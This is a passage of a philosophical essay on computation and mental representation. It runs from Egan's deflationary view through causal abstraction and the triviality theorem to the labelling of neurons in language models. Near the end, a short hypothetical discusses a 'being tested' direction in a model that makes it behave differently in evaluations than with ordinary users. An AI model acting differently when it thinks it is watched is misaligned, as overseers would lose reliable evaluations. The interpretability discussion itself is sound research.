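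Dewhurst denies that anything has to settle the matter. In his view, the table of voltages already describes the computation, and "AND" and "OR" are labels added for convenience. But a second gate, whose output is 5 volts if either input is 5 volts, poses a problem for this view. If voltages identify the computation, the two gates differ, but then a gate that runs on water pressure can't perform the same computation as either of them, so computation is no longer medium-independent. If only the pattern matters, the two electrical gates perform the same computation, because each has one digit that it outputs only when it receives that digit twice. Yet swapping one for the other can stop a circuit from working. Dewhurst can say that the gates differ because they share a circuit in which 5 volts is always the same digit, but this appeals to something outside the gates.

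Piccinini explicitly holds that what a component computes depends on how it interacts with the parts around it. Egan makes a similar point about the robot arm in *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir*. The set-ups differ in which voltages reach the gate and what happens as a result, and these are causal facts rather than facts about representation. Egan thinks that once we have specified them, no question remains that requires an appeal to content.

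This is a good reply about the gate, but Shagrir notes that the problem can return for the system as a whole. In the first set-up, the arm moves if either sensor is pressed. We could equally say that the arm stays still if both sensors are free, which sounds like AND. Both descriptions fit the same wiring, so we can't use the wiring to choose between them. Nir Fresco, Marc Artiga and Marty Wolf therefore use the environment instead. If the arm's function is to grip objects, for example, we want to explain contact and movement, so OR is the natural description.

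An account that goes this far has much in common with Dretske's theory of content, which also relies on functions and on conditions in the world. This similarity doesn't make the semantic view correct, because if function and environment determine what the voltages represent, they can also determine what the gate computes, without content as an intermediate step. Shagrir has shown that a component's internal workings don't always determine what it computes, but he hasn't shown that only content can determine it.

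### Are computational models literally true?

In *The Idealized Mind* (2025), the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff raises a more basic doubt. He argues that computational models of the brain are idealisations, so their success doesn't show that brains compute. His main example is David Marr's theory that the visual system computes the Laplacian of a Gaussian to detect edges. The Gaussian blurs the image slightly to remove specks, and the Laplacian uses second derivatives to help locate abrupt changes in brightness. In *Author’s Reply to Frances Egan*, Kirchhoff points out that the mathematics assumes a continuous image without noise and a blur that extends to infinity, neither of which a brain could have.

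Egan replies in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute* that a model can leave out noise and still be approximately true. The mathematics is meant to describe a real property of the visual system, the causal organisation that lets it detect edges. She adds that every physical system is subject to noise, so Kirchhoff's argument would also show that laptops don't compute. Maley makes the same objection in *Comments on The Idealized Mind*.

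Kirchhoff denies that his view has this result. In *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, he says that a computer can calculate the function to any finite precision we choose, whereas we have no evidence that nervous systems compute anything. But a pocket calculator with an eight-digit display still computes, although its precision is fixed. If approximation is enough for the calculator, Kirchhoff needs another reason to exclude brains.

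The dispute matters less for artificial networks, because we know exactly which arithmetic they perform, including how they round numbers. But we usually don't know whether that arithmetic amounts to a simpler series of steps that we could understand.

### Causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction to explain what it takes for a system to implement an algorithm. They treat the algorithm as a causal model, in which each variable depends on others by a definite rule. A system implements it only if we can match the algorithm's variables with parts of the system so that changing a part has the effect the algorithm predicts from changing the matching variable. They call this principle "no computation without abstraction", and it makes no reference to content. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops the formal theory, compares studying a large network to studying the weather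 or an economy, because each has a huge number of small, densely connected parts.

Their example is a task that psychologists give to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects, such as two shapes and two faces, and has to judge whether the pairs match, meaning that the objects are the same in both pairs or different in both. Two diamonds match two smiling faces, and a diamond and a circle match a smiling face and a frowning one, but two diamonds do not match a smiling face and a frowning one. Humans and chimpanzees can learn this task, but pigeons have not shown that they can.

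An obvious algorithm sets B₁ to 1 if the first two objects match and to 0 if they don't, and sets B₂ in the same way for the other two. It then outputs "same" if B₁ equals B₂ and "different" otherwise.

Geiger and colleagues also give a small network for the task. It has four inputs, x₁ to x₄, each of which is 0 or 1, and two layers of hidden units:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
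- h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)
- k₁ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄) and k₂ = max(0, h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)
- k₃ = h₁ + h₂ and k₄ = h₃ + h₄
- y = max(0, k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄)

An output of 0 means "same", and anything higher means "different". The first hidden layer is two copies of the edge network's hidden units, one for each pair.

When the input is (1, 1, 0, 0), both pairs match, so every hidden unit is 0, y is 0 and the answer is "same". When the input is (1, 0, 1, 1), only the first pair differs. Then h₁ = 1, which makes k₁ and k₃ both 1, so y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 and the answer is "different". The last two output weights have to be slightly above −1, because at exactly −1 this input would also give y = 0.

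To test whether the network follows the algorithm, we match B₁ with h₁ and h₂ together, counting B₁ as 1 if h₁ and h₂ are equal. We match B₂ with h₃ and h₄ in the same way, then patch activations from one run into another.

| Run | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | k₁, k₂, k₃, k₄ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | same |
| (1, 0, 1, 1) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | different |
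| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | different |
| (0, 0, 1, 0), with h₁ and h₂ from (1, 0, 1, 1) | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | same |

The last row is the important one. Both of the runs it combines output "different", but the patched run outputs "same". The algorithm predicts this because the patch changes B₁ from 1 to 0, and B₂ is already 0.

Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Geiger, Zhengxuan Wu, Christopher Potts and others looked for the same algorithm in a network that had learned the task. They couldn't match the algorithm's variables with sets of units, but they could match them with directions after rotating the axes of the activation space. Geiger and colleagues call such a redescription of the hidden states a translation. It must lose no information, so that every hidden state has exactly one new description.

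Some translations are much stranger than a rotation. Suppose one part of a circuit, D₁, computes whether the first pair matches, and another, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, but no part computes whether the second pair matches. We can still define B₂ as 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal, and this always gives the right value. But to set B₁ to 0 without changing B₂, we would have to set D₁ to 0 and rewire D₂ to output "same" exactly when the second pair differs. This circuit passes the test if we allow any translation, though many people would deny that it follows the three-step algorithm.

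### The triviality theorem

Philosophers have worried for decades that it is too easy to match physical states with computational ones. Suppose the sun warms a rock one degree at a time. If we label its successive temperatures 0, 1, 0 and 1, the rock seems to implement a device that keeps switching between 0 and 1. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, by such a loose standard, any sufficiently complex object implements a huge range of computations. The usual remedy is to also require the states to cause one another in the right way. The rock doesn't meet this requirement because the sun, rather than its present temperature, makes it warmer.

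Causal abstraction includes that remedy, since it requires the right results under interventions. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that it is still too easy to satisfy if we allow arbitrary translations. Their theorem says that any network implements any algorithm, provided that:

1. the possible inputs can be put in a list, as all strings of text can;
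2. different inputs produce different hidden states in every layer;
3. every layer has some hidden state that leads to each possible output;
4. the network has enough units, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps;
5. the network solves the task, giving the same answers as the algorithm on ordinary runs.

The second condition is important because, if no two inputs share a hidden state, a complicated enough translation can identify the input from the hidden state. It can then calculate what the algorithm would have calculated from that input and store the result in a new variable. The third condition ensures that when a researcher changes this variable, the translation can always map the new value to a hidden state that leads to the required answer. In effect, the translation contains the algorithm's steps, even if the network does not carry them out.

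The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. In one task, a language model reads about two friends, such as Juana and Kristi, who find a mango. The text stops as Kristi hands it over, and the model has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm first checks the order of the names. Using non-linear translations, Sutter and colleagues matched this algorithm perfectly to language models whose weights were still random. One model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a powerful translation made it appear to follow the algorithm almost perfectly from the start. Linear translations tracked the model's actual progress more closely.

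### Too many contents

The theorem is also a problem for representation, because many philosophers think a state gets its content at least partly from its causal role. Geiger and colleagues suggest that once we know what the inputs and outputs mean, the algorithm supplies meanings for the steps in between. If x₃ and x₄ stand for two faces, h₃ and h₄ together represent whether the faces have the same expression. They meet Harding's criteria because they carry that information, the network uses it, and an intervention can make it wrong.

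If one network implements many algorithms, it gets many sets of contents. Sutter and colleagues consider one algorithm for the same-or-different task that judges both pairs separately, a second that judges only the first pair separately, and a third that copies the first object and does everything else in one step. By the theorem, a network that meets the conditions implements all three, along with every other algorithm that solves the task and fits in the network. Under the first algorithm, the network would represent whether the second pair matches, but under the second it would have no separate representation of this. If a claim about content holds for every such network, we learn nothing from it about how this one works, which is the kind of triviality Ramsey complained of.

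Agreement under interventions also doesn't identify a vehicle. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that such agreement doesn't show where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is represented. In the circuit with D₁ and D₂, for example, B₂ corresponds to a relation between two parts, not to a state of either.

A defender of the semantic view might use content to rule out the unwanted algorithms, but then something other than the algorithm must determine that content. The explanation would be circular if a state represented sameness because of its role in the algorithm, and the network followed that algorithm because the state represented sameness.

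Geiger and colleagues point out that the theorem can also be good news, because it shows that for any algorithm that solves the task, some set of interventions on the network will produce the effects the algorithm predicts. On a popular account of causal explanation, a good explanation provides this kind of control. But the interventions can be too complicated for anyone to find. Sutter and colleagues never found a good match for the algorithm that copies the first object, even though one should exist in principle.

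### Would linear translations be enough?

Allowing only simple translations, such as linear ones, excludes the translations in the proof but not all misleading matches. In the edge network, h₁ − h₂ indicates which side of the image is brighter, but removing this information leaves the output unchanged. Describing each hidden state by h₁ − h₂ and h₂ instead of by h₁ and h₂ is a linear translation that loses no information.

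A bright-right image has the hidden state (0, 0.7), so h₁ − h₂ is −0.7. If we replace that difference with 0.7, its value for a bright-left image, and keep h₂ at 0.7, then h₁ becomes 1.4 and the output rises from 0.7 to 2.1. The network then seems to respond more strongly when the left side is brighter, although its outputs for the two images are normally identical. The output changes because the replacement moves the hidden state along both the direction that carries information about the image and another direction that affects the output.

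*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing in language models. One test made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the next verb was singular or plural, as if English required "the man is" but "the woman are". This result is harmless because nobody would believe that a competent model follows such a rule. The second case is more worrying because a model might well use the supposed step.

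To add 27 and 64, people carry a one from the units to the tens. Sutter and colleagues looked for this step in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. Replacing the carry with its value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should have changed the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone could not produce such changes reliably, but a slightly more flexible linear translation could. Yet when the researchers removed the two dimensions that the translation used, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. They could also use the supposed carry to change answers by amounts other than ten. The removal test isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, but together these results strongly suggest that the translation created the connection between those dimensions and the carry.

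### Prediction in new cases

Geiger and colleagues' main reply to the theorem is that a good explanation should predict what a system will do in untested situations. Suppose a child who succeeds with shapes and faces can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If she really follows the three-step algorithm, she should succeed with arrows too. A translation built around particular inputs gives us no reason to expect this.

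Their small network does well by this standard. We matched it with the algorithm only for inputs of 0s and 1s, but the same match works for many other numbers. With (3, 5, 7, 2), the differences within the pairs are 2 and 5, so k₁ to k₄ are 0, 3, 2 and 5. The output is max(0, 3 − 6.93) = 0, which correctly means "same" because both pairs differ. With (4, 4, 7, 2), only the second pair differs. The output is 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, which correctly means "different".

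Experiments support the reply up to a point. Sutter and colleagues' translation for the task about Juana and Kristi failed on names that were not in its training data. They describe the translations in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. By contrast, Geiger and colleagues cite research by Jing Huang and others, who used only linear translations to find causal variables in language models. Those variables helped predict how the models would do on variants of a task, such as a question about prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

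But successful predictions about new examples of the same kind aren't enough. The misleading carry in Llama also worked on sums that the researchers had held back from training. A prediction about the model's ordinary behaviour exposed it. If the model used those two dimensions to carry, it should have made many more mistakes without them, but it didn't. The reply is therefore strongest if it requires an algorithm to predict both what the network does on its own, including when parts of it are missing, and what it does when researchers intervene through a translation.

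Even this stricter version doesn't always give a single answer. Two algorithms may yield the same predictions for every test anyone cares to run, and the range of tests that matters depends on what we want to explain. Geiger and colleagues accept this because they think good explanations suit the interests and background knowledge of the people who use them.

Prediction also supports claims about algorithms better than claims about content. The three-step algorithm predicts that the network will answer "same" to (3, 5, 7, 2) whether the numbers describe faces, arrows or share prices. We don't need to say that x₃ and x₄ stand for faces until we connect the network to something like a camera and want to explain why a shadow across one face made it give the wrong answer.

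## Content as an explanatory gloss

If someone connects the same-or-different network to a camera, it becomes natural to say that x₃ and x₄ stand for faces. Egan thinks that saying so can be useful without being part of the explanation of how the network works. Her book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) applies this view to the brain. Egan summarises it in three claims:

- Calling a state a representation doesn't presuppose any special relation between the state and what it is about.
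- Content is not essential to a state. The same kind of state could have had a different content, or none.
- Attributing content always serves some purpose of the person who attributes it.

### Two mappings in an adder

Suppose a device takes two voltages and outputs roughly their sum, so that 2.1 and 2.9 volts produce 5.1 volts. To describe it as adding whole numbers, Egan needs two mappings. The realisation function groups physical states that play the same causal role, so it might put every voltage close to 2 into one computational state, s₂. The interpretation function then assigns a number to each computational state.

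| | First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical state | 2.1 volts | 2.9 volts | 5.1 volts |
| Computational state | s₂ | s₃ | s₅ |
| Number | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The device adds if, under these mappings, its inputs always cause the output that stands for their sum. The computational states are the vehicles, and Egan thinks they are as real as genes. Biologists group chemical structures into genes by the proteins they help produce, and ignore many chemical differences between the structures.

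Egan calls the numbers "mathematical content". They don't determine what the sums are about, since the same adder could total the sheep in two fields or the lengths of two stages of a rat's walk. Sheep and distances would be "cognitive content", which is what philosophers usually mean by content, and only this kind belongs to the gloss.

In *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, a review of Egan's book, Orlandi (2026) doubts that mathematical content counts as content. Egan compares the numbers to measurements. A stone can have a mass of seven grams without standing in any interesting relation to the number seven. Orlandi concludes that the mapping describes how the adder is organised but gives little reason to say that the adder represents numbers. Egan can accept this because she needs the numbers only to describe the organisation. It is more awkward for Ramsey, who counts an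 adder's inner states as genuine representations because they stand for numbers.

### The theory proper and the gloss

Egan calls the part of a theory that does the explaining the "theory proper". In Marr's account of how we see edges, it would contain:

- the mathematical function that the visual system computes, from light intensities to how sharply they change across the image;
- the algorithm that computes this function;
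- the neural structures and processes that carry out the algorithm;
- facts about the normal environment, such as that light tends to change sharply at the edges of objects.

The facts about the environment do much of the work that other philosophers give to content. They explain why computing this function helps an animal to get around objects, and they do so without the claim that any state is about an edge. A theorist who adds that a certain cell represents an edge is supplying the gloss. (Shagrir worries that if cognitive content settles which function a system computes, computation will turn out to be partly a gloss too.)

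Egan describes several uses for a gloss. It connects the theory to the question that prompted it, which was how animals see edges, not how cells transform intensities. It lets us sort a cell's activity into accurate responses and mistakes. It picks out one cause from the long chain that leads to the cell's firing, which helps theorists keep track of what is going on. It can also stand in for a theory that nobody has worked out yet. For example, a vision scientist may call an unknown structure an edge representation and then look for it.

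Richmond's *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* illustrates another use with the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device that calculated the positions of heavenly bodies. Researchers describe one part, a pin that moves in a slot, in terms of the Moon's uneven motion. This description gives them a ready-made model of what the part does, which they can test without first deciding whether the gears really represent the Moon.

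A commenter on Egan's summary objected that the gloss must come first, because the scientist starts with an ability such as catching prey, which is already described in terms of goals and objects. Egan agrees that the question is about something intentional but denies that the answer has to be. Similarly, someone can ask why the sun rises and get an answer that describes the Earth turning rather than the sun moving.

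### One frog, three glosses

In the frog's normal surroundings, the state that triggers its strike correlates with flies, food and small dark moving things. Philosophers who base content on natural selection have defended each of the three as the state's content. For Egan, the content depends on the theorist's purpose, and the choice determines which strikes count as mistakes.

| Content in the gloss | What the theorist is explaining | Strike at a fly | Strike at an edible beetle | Strike at a pellet |
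|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | The frog's place in its habitat | Correct | Mistake | Mistake |
| Frog food | How the frog stays alive | Correct | Correct | Mistake |
| Small dark moving thing | How the visual mechanism works | Correct | Correct | Correct |

Describing the content as "fly" draws attention to what normally causes the state, while "food" draws attention to what the strike does for the frog. Even the cause can be described in more than one way, because anything that detects flies equally detects undetached parts of flies. Egan says we settle on "fly" because our language has a word for it, not because of a fact about frogs.

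Orlandi isn't persuaded. We may be unable to say exactly what the state represents, but it doesn't follow that it represents nothing, or that its content depends on our interests. Some attributions are plainly wrong, given how the mechanism works and where the animal lives. Egan accepts the last point, and says that a system's states could represent share prices only if they tracked the market. So both rule out share prices but disagree about the remaining candidates. A realist could say that the content is somewhat vague, but then couldn't say whether a strike at a pellet is a mistake, and explaining such mistakes was one of the main reasons to attribute content. Egan can say when a strike is a mistake and why theorists disagree.

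Orlandi also objects that Egan begs the question when she says that the same kind of state could have had another content. Suppose the auditory system computes the same function as Marr's edge detector. Its states are of the same kind as the visual ones only if we classify states by their mathematics, and the realist disputes that classification. Orlandi points out that an aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or as a tyre gauge, depending on what it measures. The example fits Egan's view about as well as Orlandi's, since an engineer can explain once how the instrument responds to pressure and then add what each use requires. But it shows that Egan needs a reason to prefer the mathematical classification.

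### Real vehicles without real contents

Fictionalists treat talk of mental representation as a convenient fiction, as when a teacher describes electrons as tiny planets. Egan disagrees because fictional things can't cause anything, whereas the frog's state causes it to strike. On her view the state is real, and only its content depends on the gloss.

Dennett's intentional stance is a way of predicting a system's behavior by attributing to it the beliefs and desires it would be rational for it to have. Dennett thinks a system has beliefs if this strategy reliably predicts what it does, largely regardless of how it works inside. The chess program that "thinks it should get its queen out early" could have that belief even if no state inside it represents the thought. For Egan, a theory can posit representations only after it has picked out inner states that play causal roles, and those states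 must play their roles whether or not anyone interprets them.

Egan applies this rule to Bayesian psychology, which models perception as a calculation of probabilities. Michael Rescorla argues that such models need content because they describe perceptual states as estimates of things like shape. Egan replies that most of these models don't yet specify which inner states do the calculating, so they aren't committed to representations in her sense ("no vehicles, no representations").

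Rosa Cao's pragmatism goes further than Egan's. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, describe Cao as a pragmatist about vehicles as well as contents. On such a view, researchers' purposes help determine which part of the brain counts as the representation, as well as what it represents.

### Does a gloss meet Ramsey's challenge?

On Egan's account, the hidden units of a connectionist model are representations if they help to produce some cognitive capacity and a gloss assigns them contents. Without the gloss, they would be what Ramsey calls relays. Ramsey thinks a state should count as a representation because of what it does, so he could object that Egan's account leaves representation out.

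Egan replies that representation ought to disappear from the explanation. A scientific explanation of representation must at some point stop mentioning it, and whatever is left will look like mere relays. Biochemists explained life without appealing to a life force, and nobody counts this as a failure to explain life. She also rejects the demand that content help to explain what a state does. In her view, this reverses the order of explanation, because a content attribution summarises a state's causes and effects.

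The comparison with life is only partly convincing. Biochemists can point to processes that occur in a frog and not in a rock, but Egan offers no such difference between the frog's state and a thermostat's strip. She says her account has no implications for Watt governors or Venus flytraps because it concerns only theories of cognitive capacities. She therefore sets Ramsey's status question aside, for reasons she defends, without answering it.

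Chirimuuta, in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, thinks Egan concedes too much to people who want to eliminate content. If scientific explanations may mention only causes, then they leave out content because of that rule, not because anyone has discovered that content is unreal. In Brains Blog's *Author’s Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, Egan denies that we have to choose between the scientific and the everyday picture. People attribute beliefs to one another partly to predict behaviour and partly to hold it to standards of rationality, and she does not want them to stop.

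### Heemskerk: the same function with different contents

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, argues against Egan using Egan's own conditions. According to Heemskerk, Egan allows content into the theory proper only if scientists use it to tell states apart and a natural relation, rather than the scientists' convenience, determines it. Heemskerk argues that Le Chang and Doris Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition in macaques meets both conditions.

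Chang and Tsao described each face with 50 numbers, half for its shape, such as the hairline and the width of the face, and half for its appearance, such as the texture and hue of the skin. They found that each cell's response was close to a dot product, the sum of the face's numbers after each is multiplied by the cell's weight for it. Suppose there were only two numbers, and a face scored 3 for shape and 2 for appearance. A cell with weights (1, 0) would respond with 3 and a cell with weights (0, 1) with 2. Both cells compute a dot product, so Heemskerk concludes that what distinguishes them is their content, which is shape for the first and appearance for the second.

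One could reply that the weights are themselves a mathematical difference between the cells. Heemskerk answers that no mathematical principle determines the weights, which just record the external features that a cell responds to. This is true, but Egan's theory proper includes correlations between inner states and external features, so she can also distinguish the cells by the features they respond to, without mentioning content.

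Heemskerk's better argument concerns what the rest of the brain can decode. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times a second for blue, but later neurons treat any rate above 50 as 50. A researcher recording from the neuron could distinguish the colours, but the animal couldn't. If content must be something that later areas can decode, then facts about the brain limit what the content can be, and a change in content will change what the system does or how it does it. Chang and Tsao showed that researchers can reconstruct a face from the activity of about 200 cells. Heemskerk acknowledges that further tests are needed to show that the brain decodes this activity in the same way.

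Decoding is a stricter requirement than correlation, and it would remove some of the freedom Egan gives theorists by ruling out many contents they might find convenient. But decoding is still a fact about causes, and Egan could add it to the theory proper. To show that the theory needs content, Heemskerk would have to show that the theory needs the idea of a cell being wrong. Chang and Tsao's account predicts how a cell will respond to a given face, and the prediction is the same whether or not anyone calls the response accurate.

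The two also agree about much of what neuroscientists say. Chang and Tsao define "shape" precisely but use "face" in its ordinary sense, so Heemskerk treats the claim that the cells they studied represent faces as a gloss. By this standard, most labels researchers attach to parts of language models are glosses too.

### Labels in language models

To label a neuron or a feature, a researcher or another language model typically reads passages that activate it and writes a short description of what they have in common. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026; published by Anthropic) shows how much such a description can leave out. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B pushes the model towards the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated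 description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

The two ways of labelling this neuron resemble "fly" and "food" for the frog, since one describes its causes and the other its effects. The theory proper would specify when the neuron activates, what fixed vector it then adds to the hidden state, what later layers do with the result and what kind of text the model normally receives. People need a label for the causes to detect a topic and a label for the effects to steer the model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used both kinds of evidence to choose neurons. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as using trained methods.

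Labels can also be tested. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and then checked, among other things, how well the descriptions predicted when the neurons would fire. A description that passes is a good summary of a correlation, which Egan would put in the theory proper, but it doesn't settle what counts as an error. One of their neurons responds to Colorado but has a rare second "mode" for tornadoes. A response to a tornado is a false alarm for someone using the neuron to find texts about Colorado, but someone auditing the model would count it as part of what the neuron does and consider a label that omits it wrong.

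Labels for neurons also depend on the normal environment. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people took up interpretability research partly to anticipate problematic behaviour in unexpected situations. A label that fits a neuron's behaviour on ordinary text may not fit in those situations. Similarly, in Egan's frog example, "fly" is a reasonable gloss only where most small dark moving things are flies.

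Many labels are also placeholders. If researchers know that a feature responds to legal language but don't know what algorithm it takes part in, the label has little theory to gloss yet. Researchers can still use the label, as long as they don't mistake it for the explanation.

### Do vehicles depend on content?

Mace and Roskies's main objection is that scientists can't find the vehicles without assigning contents. Neuroscientists look for activity that correlates with something they take to be its content, such as a feature of a stimulus. They then revise their ideas about the vehicle, the content and the computation together. They may start with a cell's firing rate and end up with the timing of its spikes, or move from one cell to a population. Mace and Roskies argue that if content plays this role, it must be part of the theory. They suspect that Egan's position is unstable, and say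 Ramsey does too. They think it will collapse into either pragmatism about both vehicles and contents or full realism.

Research on memory shows how hard it can be to identify a vehicle. Mace notes in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience* that scientists have proposed molecules, connections between neurons, and groups of neurons as a memory's physical trace. If a researcher adds a few neurons to such a group, it is unclear whether the result is a better estimate of the same vehicle or a different vehicle. It is also hard to alter one candidate without altering the others. Mace takes these problems as a reason for pragmatism about vehicles.

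In Brains Blog's *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan distinguishes a content from the facts that help determine it. One such fact is that a cell's firing correlates with a stimulus, and this correlation belongs in the theory whether or not anyone says that the cell represents the stimulus. Scientists may begin with a provisional content, but its role in the discovery doesn't make it part of what they discovered. She adds that scientists want their theories to hold in environments where the original gloss would make no sense.

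Language models are a good test of this exchange because researchers can change a single activation and leave everything else alone. Researchers still disagree about what the vehicles are. Many turned from neurons to directions because of cases like a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that researchers misread this evidence and that a network's own neurons are its natural units. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Among the skeptics, Christopher Potts called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated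 that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings.

If Cammarata is right about the V shape, the example supports Mace and Roskies. The neuron seemed a poor vehicle when its label was "cat or car" and a good one when its label was "V shape", although its activations were the same under both labels. Shone and Dunlap's results also depend on judgments about content. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and someone had to decide which concepts were unrelated.

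Other evidence in the dispute doesn't involve labels. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active parts of each layer and set the rest to zero, and the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in error in 23 models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to stay within that limit fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Researchers can therefore argue about whether neurons are convenient units without saying what any of them means, as Egan would expect. But such measurements may not favour one set of units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. If two sets of units do equally well,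 researchers may prefer the one that is easier to label.

Even complete causal knowledge may not single out one set of vehicles. In the edge network, the function max(0, …) acts on each hidden unit separately. If it acted instead on the sum and difference of the values coming into the two units, the output would be 1.4 for the bright-left image and 0 for its mirror image, whereas both are now 0.7. We therefore need the units to explain how the network produces the hidden state. But the output unit only adds h₁ and h₂, so it responds to the direction (1, 1), and we need that direction to explain what the network does with the hidden state.

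What we count as the vehicle thus depends partly on the question we ask, which is part of what pragmatists like Cao and Mace maintain. Yet both answers describe real causal structure, and we can give them without saying that anything stands for an edge. Egan can keep her realism about vehicles if she allows that one network has several sets of them. Language models may also have several sets, since neurons determine what a layer adds to the hidden state while later layers respond to directions in that state.

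## What interpretability keeps and loses without representational talk

If content is only a gloss, as Egan holds, researchers should be able to delete it from their claims and keep their results. To test this, the table restates three typical claims about language models using only causes, correlations and interventions.

| Claim | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| "This feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge." | This direction in the hidden state is most active when the input mentions or shows the bridge, and amplifying it makes the model write about the bridge. |
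| "The model knows this statement is false." | The hidden state for this statement resembles those for other false statements, and shifting it towards those for true ones makes the model treat the statement as true. |
| "The model represents that it is being tested." | This direction is more active in evaluations than in ordinary use, and removing it makes the model behave in evaluations more as it does with ordinary users. |

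The first claim comes from a 2024 experiment in which Templeton and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe the evidence for that label in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. The feature responded to many descriptions of the bridge, in different languages, and to pictures of it. It activated most strongly only for this bridge. When the researchers amplified the feature, the model kept mentioning the bridge, and named it when asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

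All of this evidence concerns correlations or effects, so the rewrite keeps it. The rewrite also keeps the predictions that researchers test by intervening, since we can make them without saying that the feature stands for anything. Ablating the feature should make the model worse at naming the orange bridge in San Francisco. Patching it into a run on a garbled version of the question should help restore the name, and steering with it should make the model mention the bridge in unrelated conversations.

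### Mistakes

Suppose the feature is also strongly active for a photograph of the 25 de Abril Bridge in Lisbon, another red suspension bridge. Someone who says the feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge can say the model mistook one bridge for another. On the rewritten claim, the Lisbon bridge could be just one more thing that activates the feature. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* argues that most interpretability research doesn't deal with this problem.

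Researchers can label the photographs themselves and count the Lisbon one as a false positive. But what counts as an error then depends on the label someone has chosen, as it did with the frog's strikes.

The idea of a mistake can also suggest an experiment. If the feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge, adding the caption "Lisbon" should make it less active, because the caption is evidence that the image shows a different bridge. If the feature merely responds to red suspension bridges, the caption should make little difference. The rewrite without representational talk can include either result as a causal fact, but it gave us no reason to try the caption.

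Representational talk matters more for the claim about testing. If an AI agent handles a real bank transfer carelessly while the "test" direction is active, its developers will want to say that it wrongly took the transfer for a test. If they call the activation a false positive instead, they still know to keep the direction inactive during real tasks, which may be all they need. But they don't yet know whether the direction concerns the model's own situation. To find out, they could give the model a newspaper article about an evaluation of another model. If the direction is just as active, it probably responds to the topic of testing, and "the model represents that it is being tested" is too strong a claim.

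### Yetman: generalising beyond a look-up table

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that non-representational explanations of language models fail in some cases. The rival explanation Yetman considers is that the model works as a look-up table, which pairs inputs with outputs. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't contain the answer to 13 × 12. If a language model only looked up patterns from its training data, it should also fail on inputs unlike any in that data.

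Yetman describes two experiments in which models did not fail in this way. In one, Li and colleagues retrained Othello-GPT on data that left out a quarter of the game's possible lines of play. In ordinary games, 99.98% of its moves were legal, compared with 99.99% for the original model. In the other, Patel and Pavlick gave a language model sixty colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three guesses 34% of the time. When they reassigned the names to different codes but preserved the relations between the colours, the model scored 36%. When they shuffled the names at random, it scored 13%. Memorised pairs of codes and names would not have helped with the changed codes.

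Yetman concludes that representations are the best explanation, and gives four conditions that are together sufficient for one:

- The state carries information about some feature.
- The system can exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that small changes in circumstances don't disrupt.
- The state plays a causal role in that behaviour.

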